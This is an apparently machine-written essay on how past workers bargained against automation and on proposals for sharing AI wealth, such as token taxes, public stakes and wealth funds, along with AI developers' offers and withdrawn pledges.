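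The miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement. To win, the government only had to get through one strike. It didn't need a permanent replacement for coal, which Britain kept burning for electricity until 2024. The miners had mostly used the years when their bargaining position was strong to raise their pay, which gave them no way to stop the closures a decade later.

### Handloom weavers

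In the 1790s, the position of English handloom weavers resembled one described by Korinek and Suh's model. Machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it, so weavers' earnings rose. Edmund Cartwright had developed the idea of a powered loom in 1784, but it posed little threat for many years, according to the local history site Cottontown, and high wages drew many people into the trade.

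High wages also encouraged the machine's development. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that they made even an inefficient power loom worth using. In an invented example, a machine that costs 15 shillings a week for each weaver it replaces loses money if weavers earn 12 shillings and saves money if they earn 20. The years when a group can bargain best may therefore also be the years when its customers have the most reason to invest in replacing it.

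The weavers had about 40 years between Cartwright's idea for a power loom and its widespread use. By contemporary estimates, Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833. But the weavers could do little with this warning because they worked at home in scattered villages, few could vote, and Parliament restricted unions until 1824. Parliament also rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808.

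Some weavers joined the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, though many Luddites were stocking knitters or cloth finishers. In 1812, crowds in Lancashire attacked mills that used power looms. Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death, and the government sent troops. The weavers won no lasting terms, and most of their trade eventually disappeared.

### Musicians

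American musicians made the recordings that replaced them. Sound films put thousands of theater musicians out of work in the late 1920s, and by the early 1940s radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records where people had once hired bands. In August 1942, the American Federation of Musicians barred its roughly 136,000 members from making new records.

The union wanted companies to pay a royalty on each record, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. Companies refused and asked the National War Labor Board, a federal agency, to order musicians back to work, according to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*. Meanwhile, the companies could sell older recordings and record singers, who did not belong to the union.

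Decca settled in September 1943, but RCA and Columbia held out for another year. The government then began to lift its wartime restrictions on shellac, which was used to press records. WorldHistory.us reports that the two companies feared Decca would flood the market, and they gave in on November 9, 1944. The union had split the industry by settling with one company first, as Libya later did with Occidental. President Roosevelt had asked the union to end the ban, but it did not. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) includes the phrase "Roosevelt Couldn't End That One" in the title of its chapter on the ban.

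The fee was 1% of the price, from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, according to Motion Picture Herald (1944). The money paid musicians to give free public concerts across the United States and Canada, as Defrancesco describes. In 1947 Congress banned employers from paying into funds that a union controlled alone. The musicians stopped recording again in 1948, and an independent trustee took over the payments. The original terms had lasted about four years. The idea of a royalty for live music survived, but the royalty did not stop records from replacing live bands.

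### Hollywood writers

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. AI began as one of their lesser demands but became the most important one on the picket line, according to Fortune (2023). Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* reports that studios had first offered annual meetings about the technology.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated script and pay only a rewrite fee, can't force a writer to use AI, and must disclose any AI material it provides. But studios can still use AI, and the guild did not win a ban on training models with its members' scripts. Studios gave up relatively little by accepting these limits in 2023, because AI could not yet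 write a good script.

In April 2026 the guild renewed the limits in a contract that runs to May 1, 2030. It also wanted studios to pay writers when AI companies train on the writers' work, but dropped the demand when the studios refused, according to *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026). Studios must now notify the guild if they license scripts for training, and the guild can ask to discuss payment.

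TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reports that studios cited the recent collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI as evidence that they had no serious licensing income to share. The guild put more effort into rescuing its health plan. It won $321 million in additional funding, according to WGA (2026), and accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one.

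The guild also had fewer jobs to bargain over. WGA's *Writer Employment Snapshot* counts 3,138 television writing jobs in the 2022–23 season and 1,819 in the next, a fall of 42%. According to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*, the guild blamed the decline of cable television, cuts in streaming and the studios' slowness to settle the strike, rather than AI. Writers have kept their AI terms but lost bargaining power for other reasons. They will next negotiate in 2030, when AI may write much better scripts.

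### The six cases side by side

| Group | What it could withhold | Substitute | From first warning to lost leverage | Bargained in time? | What it got | How long the terms lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | Cloth | Power looms | About 40 years from 1784 | No | No lasting terms | None to last |
| Musicians | New recordings | Old records, singers | Still strong in 1944, after some 15 years of warning | Yes | 1% royalty for a union fund | About 4 years, then under a trustee |
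| West Coast dockworkers | Port labor, consent to new methods | Forklifts, then containers | Fewer jobs after 1957, but leverage not lost | Yes | $29 million, pay guarantee, no layoffs | To 1966; pay guarantee restored in 1972 |
| New York printers | Typesetting, consent to automation | Photocomposition | About 10 years, to May 1974 | Barely | Guaranteed jobs for 1,785 people | Up to a working life |
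| British miners | Coal | Coal stocks, oil, working miners | 8 years from the 1977 plan | On pay, but not on closures | Raises in 1972 and 1974, nothing in 1985 | No protection from closures by 1985 |
| Hollywood writers | Scripts | Generative AI | Not lost by late 2026 | Yes | Limits on how studios use AI | Since 2023, now to May 2030 |

### How leverage ran out

Most of these trades shrank over decades, but their power to strike could disappear much faster. The printers still had jobs when they learned that the Daily News could publish without them. The miners made a government retreat in 1981 and lost to the same government four years later. Employment is therefore a poor guide to leverage, as in the earlier call center example. To judge their leverage without striking, workers need to know how much of the work their employer could do without them, which Powers had to disguise himself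 to learn.

Employers did best where they could store the product or bring in a substitute before a strike. The government stockpiled coal, and the Daily News had its new equipment ready. Dock strikes were harder to prepare for, because a ship can't be unloaded before it arrives.

The same difference matters for people who supply AI developers. A company can keep selling access to a trained model, much as it can keep selling a record, after the people whose work went into it stop contributing. The musicians had leverage because the public wanted new songs and one record company was willing to supply them. A data strike would give contributors leverage only if there were a similar demand for new material.

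How a deal divided the gains also affected who benefited. The dockworkers' first fund and the printers' guarantees covered people already in the trade, so the protection shrank as they retired. The musicians tied payment to each record sold, and the writers' limits also apply to future writers if they work under a guild contract. Tying terms to the product protects more people, but the protection weakens if sales fall or production moves to companies outside the agreement.

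Governments rarely stayed neutral, so even workers who could beat their employers had reason to worry about what officials would do next. During the 1971 dock strike, President Nixon obtained an injunction that sent dockworkers back to work for 80 days, and a federal board later cut their first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. A judge then struck down a tax on containers that employers had agreed to pay. Governments openly opposed the weavers and miners. Musicians defied a president in wartime and won, but Congress changed the law three years later.

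### How far the cases carry over

The table has only six cases, and historians remember them because they were dramatic. Office typists, for example, lost most of their work to word processors without any famous bargain. A fuller sample would probably include many more groups that got nothing, so the table doesn't show that most people who bargain early win. The East Coast dockworkers' case also makes it hard to separate the effect of bargaining early from the effect of doing work that nobody could replace.

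Apart from the weavers, these groups had unions that could call a strike and sign a contract for their members. They also faced employers who needed one particular thing from them. The general public has no comparable organization, so these cases are a better guide to what DeepMind's researchers or an electricians' union might achieve than to what voters or chatbot users might.

Terms that were affordable for a small group may also be unaffordable for a large one. The dockworkers' first fund came to about $530 a year for each of some 10,000 full-time men. Prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1960, so the same terms for 160 million American workers would cost about $930 billion a year, almost 14 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A royalty like the musicians' would be easy to afford but tiny, since 1% of Anthropic's revenue would give each American about $2 a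 year. Only governments could arrange terms closer to the dockworkers' for everybody, and they would need a much larger tax base than today's AI developers provide.

Most displaced workers in these cases could look for other jobs. Weavers' children could go into the factories, and a young man shut out of printing in 1975 could learn another trade. None of these groups had to bargain while almost everyone else was losing their work too. If AI replaced most kinds of work at once, people would have a stronger reason to fight but less to live on while they did.

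## Whether a bargain struck now would hold later

Terms that the public wins at the peak of its leverage are worth little if developers can drop them afterwards. In the first bargaining example, the developer could make 40 without the public and agreed to pay it 35 of the 100 they produced together. Suppose the developer sincerely promises 35 next year too, but automation then raises its fallback to 80. Keeping the promise would leave it with only 65, so it threatens to walk away. The public, whose own fallback is still 10, settles for 15 and gets 50 over the two years instead of the 70 it expected.

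If both sides expect this, the public can ask for the missing 20 in advance. A first payment of 55 would still leave the developer 45, more than it could make alone. But if the weaker terms last ten years, the public would lose 200, more than the 100 the two sides produce in the first year.

The political scientist James Fearon used the same logic in 1995 to explain wars that leave both sides worse off. A declining state may attack because its rising rival can't commit to restraint later. Robert Powell added in 2006 that the danger comes from shifts in power that are large and fast compared with what the two sides can divide today. The public's equivalent of attacking would be to ban AI systems it would have accepted on good terms, so developers also have a reason to want promises they can't break.

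A developer could hand over shares now, giving the public a claim on many years of profit, or it could accept a rule that someone else enforces. The elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's account did something similar when they extended the vote. In the example, a penalty of 25 a year for walking away would cut the developer's fallback to 55 and keep it paying, as long as the enforcer stays strong enough to impose the penalty.

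### Who could undo the terms

| Kind of term | Who could undo it in the United States | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The developer | A new company policy |
| Company charter | Directors and shareholders | A vote, sometimes by a large majority |
| Collective agreement | The employer | Waiting for it to expire |
| Federal safety law | Congress and the president | Usually 60 of 100 Senate votes |
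| Federal tax on AI use | Congress and the president | A simple majority in each house, through a budget bill |
| Public wealth fund | The legislature | Spending the money or cutting the payments |
| Shares that citizens own | The owners, or a government that taxes or seizes them | A sale, or a law that survives in court |
| Constitutional amendment | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of each house and 38 states |

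Terms that are hard to remove are usually hard to win. The most recent amendment to the US Constitution took effect in 1992, 203 years after Congress proposed it. A tax is much easier to pass, but a later majority can repeal it just as easily. Collective agreements expire, as the Hollywood writers' limits on AI will in 2030.

A government can also end a law's effect without repealing it, by cutting the regulator's budget until nobody checks whether developers comply.

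### The right to income and control of the asset

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort plans for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. Under a universal basic income, citizens receive cash and can influence the capital only by voting for a government that can tax and regulate its owners. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state shares, so the state can also vote at company meetings and still collect dividends if a company moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" gives the shares directly to citizens, so the money doesn't pass through the state.

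The essay also describes giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a switch that shuts it down. It says this sounds "cartoonish" and would carry immense risks. But the switch would restore something like the power to strike, which people living on a government payment lack because they have nothing to withhold.

Trammell and Ho note that cash payments might last anyway, as pensions and disability benefits already do. People could also buy shares with a basic income. The essay's reasons for giving them shares instead are that many would save too little and that widespread ownership could protect everyone from the political influence of a few very rich owners.

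Alaskans have kept an asset while losing much of the income from it. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into a fund whose principal the legislature can't spend. According to Fortune (2026), the fund now holds $91 billion. The constitution doesn't protect the annual dividend paid to residents. The governor halved it in 2016 after oil prices fell, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could set the amount each year. The dividend passed $3,200 in 2022 but is $1,200 in 2026, and the fund now also helps pay for the state budget. The first dividend, $1,000 in 1982, would be worth about $3,400 today.

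Norway's constitution doesn't protect its oil fund in this way, yet the fund has held up better. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline to spend only the fund's expected return, which was set at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. Parliament could abandon the guideline with an ordinary vote. One likely reason it hasn't is that the money pays for public services that nearly all Norwegians use, and voters trust future governments to provide them. Neither fund has yet been tested in an economy that doesn't need workers.

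Owning shares may also bring less control than it seems. Norway's fund held just over 1% of Tesla in November 2025 and voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. The package passed with more than 75% of the vote. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that year, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

### Taxing tokens

A token tax would give the public income without any ownership. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes charging developers a percentage of what customers pay for a model's output. Each country would tax sales to its own customers, so a country without a frontier developer would still collect money, and developers couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centers.

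Governments would need to check the bills. The paper proposes that the cloud companies that run the models count tokens independently. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Researchers still have to make the first two methods reliable. A company that ran an open model on its own chips could avoid the tax entirely unless governments kept a register of advanced chips.

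The tax would raise little at first. The paper proposes exempting AI that businesses buy for their own operations, to avoid discouraging investment. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a 10% tax on its non-exempt sales would raise about $1.4 billion a year, or $4 per American, even if every customer were American. Without the exemption, it would raise about $20 per American.

Pressure from foreign governments could also undo such a tax. The paper warns that the United States might threaten tariffs, as it did over European taxes on digital services. Canada repealed its own digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes that several countries adopt token taxes together.

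People whose pensions depended on a large token tax would oppose its repeal. They would also have a reason to oppose limits on AI use, since those limits would reduce the tax's revenue. The public could therefore gain a secure income and become less willing to restrain developers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

The Decoder reports that a twelve-page paper OpenAI published in April 2026 called for a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes on top earners and trials of a four-day week. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes its promise that the fund would include "every citizen". But OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The money OpenAI offered with them was for outside research, in grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using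 its models.

A more specific idea emerged in the summer when, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. The report came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. The timing suggests that a government able to withhold permission can attract offers, although Altman had talked about a public fund before. But a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money by blocking its next model.

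Senator Bernie Sanders's bill calls for half of the voting shares, ten times as much. His office valued that fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. On the same assumptions, 5% would pay $100. The difference in control is even larger, because half of the votes could decide who runs a company, while 5% rarely could. The legal scholars behind the idea, in an account published by LPE Project, want the public to be "owners with a voice". In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism for a public stake existed.

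Anthropic (2026) tied its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, every American would get a capital account, which could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, the government would extend unemployment insurance, and Anthropic would support rules to slow job losses if they bound all companies equally. If unemployment rose above any previous peak, the country might need a basic income and new taxes on capital or AI use, but the company wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. It promised to pay its "fair share" but didn't say how much that was.

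The definite commitments are smaller. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic commits $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to fellowships, which together equal about two days of its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) also mentions a public benefit fund that gives money away, but people have no claim to that money as they would to a dividend. Neither company's proposals give the public a legal right to a share of its profits.

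Developers may still want a settlement out of self-interest. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei's warning to billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". He argues that conceding early will cost them less, which assumes the public's leverage will grow.

### Promises that developers have dropped

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team the following May, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. Google withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped the central promise of its 2023 safety policy, never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic said a unilateral stop would not help while its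 rivals continued.

That explanation may be sincere, and it fits the two-period example. As a developer grows and its rivals catch up, it loses more by pausing, while the penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge is still mostly bad publicity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as confirming that the company won't slow down on its own.

A company can also have a better reason to change a pledge, which is to correct a mistake in it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that fixed lists of safety requirements can direct 95% of a company's compliance work to things that hardly matter while missing the largest risks. Outsiders then have to judge whether a change corrects a mistake or removes a burden, and the company usually knows more than they do.

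Charters are harder to change than pledges, but OpenAI changed its own just as the promise in it was becoming valuable. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps was to go to its nonprofit. The company removed the caps in October 2025, when it became a more traditional for-profit. In return, the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to Fortune. The nonprofit may be better off under this arrangement if OpenAI does moderately well. But if AI replaced most human work and OpenAI earned enormous profits, about three-quarters would go to other shareholders, whereas the caps would have sent most of the money to the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge the change, and the nonprofit kept its right to appoint the company's board.

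Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust elects most of the board, while a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says that a large majority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the majority required would grow over time.

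The public has no vote in any of this, but the listing gave it one limited way to act. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over a failure to pursue its public purpose if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. At Anthropic's price in early December, that is fewer than 17,000 shares, which a union pension fund could easily buy. Winning would be difficult, because the law gives directors wide discretion in balancing profit against that purpose.

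In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders conclude that market incentives overcame both companies' founding missions. They propose turning the companies into public agencies if the businesses fail financially. Several readers replied that they didn't trust the government to run them.

### Settlements that one side writes

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall objects to the developers' offers even if they are sincere. The companies causing the disruption wrote the terms without involving the people affected, partly to preserve their own position. He calls this "enlightened absolutism applied to economic policy". He also thinks the offers are far too small to satisfy people who have lost their jobs. Instead of a shorter working week, he expects them to demand bans on AI in whole industries, a right for workers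 to refuse automation, and taxes perhaps ten times higher than developers have proposed.

Such a settlement could fail because the public never organizes, leaving nobody to make developers keep paying, or because the public does organize, rejects the deal and demands more.

Germany is a counterexample. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions, largely to draw workers away from the socialists, whose party he had banned. Workers didn't write the terms, yet the programs outlasted him, the monarchy and two world wars. But Bismarck wrote them into law, and he was responding to an existing movement. This suggests the powerful can draft a lasting settlement if others can later enforce and enlarge it. Developers' offers would be more likely to last if Congress enacted them and unions helped run the funds.

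### Acting now or measuring first

The token tax paper urges governments to act now, while Hall wants to measure job losses first, because nobody yet knows how many jobs will be lost or whose. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2025 his company supported laws that required only disclosure. In June 2026, once it was clear what its models could do to computer security, it called for mandatory testing.

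A rough calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose well-designed terms are worth 100 to the public and badly designed ones 20. Today the public has a 60% chance of choosing well, so acting now is worth 68 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20). In two years it will know which terms work, but it will win only as much of their value as its remaining leverage allows. If both sets of terms are equally likely to last, waiting is better when

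leverage in two years ÷ leverage today > 0.68

That allows leverage to fall by about 17% a year. If today's terms and later terms are not equally likely to last, the limit becomes 0.68 times the chance that today's terms will last, divided by the chance that later terms will.

| Chance that terms agreed now last | Chance that later terms last | Waiting is better if leverage in two years is above |
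|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 68% of today's |
| 50% | 80% | 43% of today's |
| 90% | 50% | 122% of today's |

The second row could describe a choice between a voluntary pledge now and a law later. The public should usually wait for the law, unless it can have both. The third row could describe shares that developers hand over now with only a promise to pay dividends later. In that case, waiting makes sense only if leverage is growing quickly. The numbers are invented and leave out any harm done during the delay. That harm could be small for a tax while unemployment is low, and very large for a rule against dangerous models.

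Governments can avoid part of the choice by passing a law now that takes effect later. Hall's self-activating triggers would work this way, and the token tax paper suggests phasing in its tax once AI profits reach a set level. The law would establish who pays, and the amount would depend on later evidence. But a trigger based on unemployment could miss people who give up looking for work, and developers might be strong enough to have the law repealed just before it cost them money.

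Shares would reduce that second risk. Anthropic argues that capital accounts have to start "before disruption is visible", because they need time to grow. Developers could also place shares now with an independent trustee, who would transfer them to the public if workers' share of national income fell below an agreed level. The public wouldn't need leverage over developers when the shares changed hands, but it would still need courts willing to enforce the trust.
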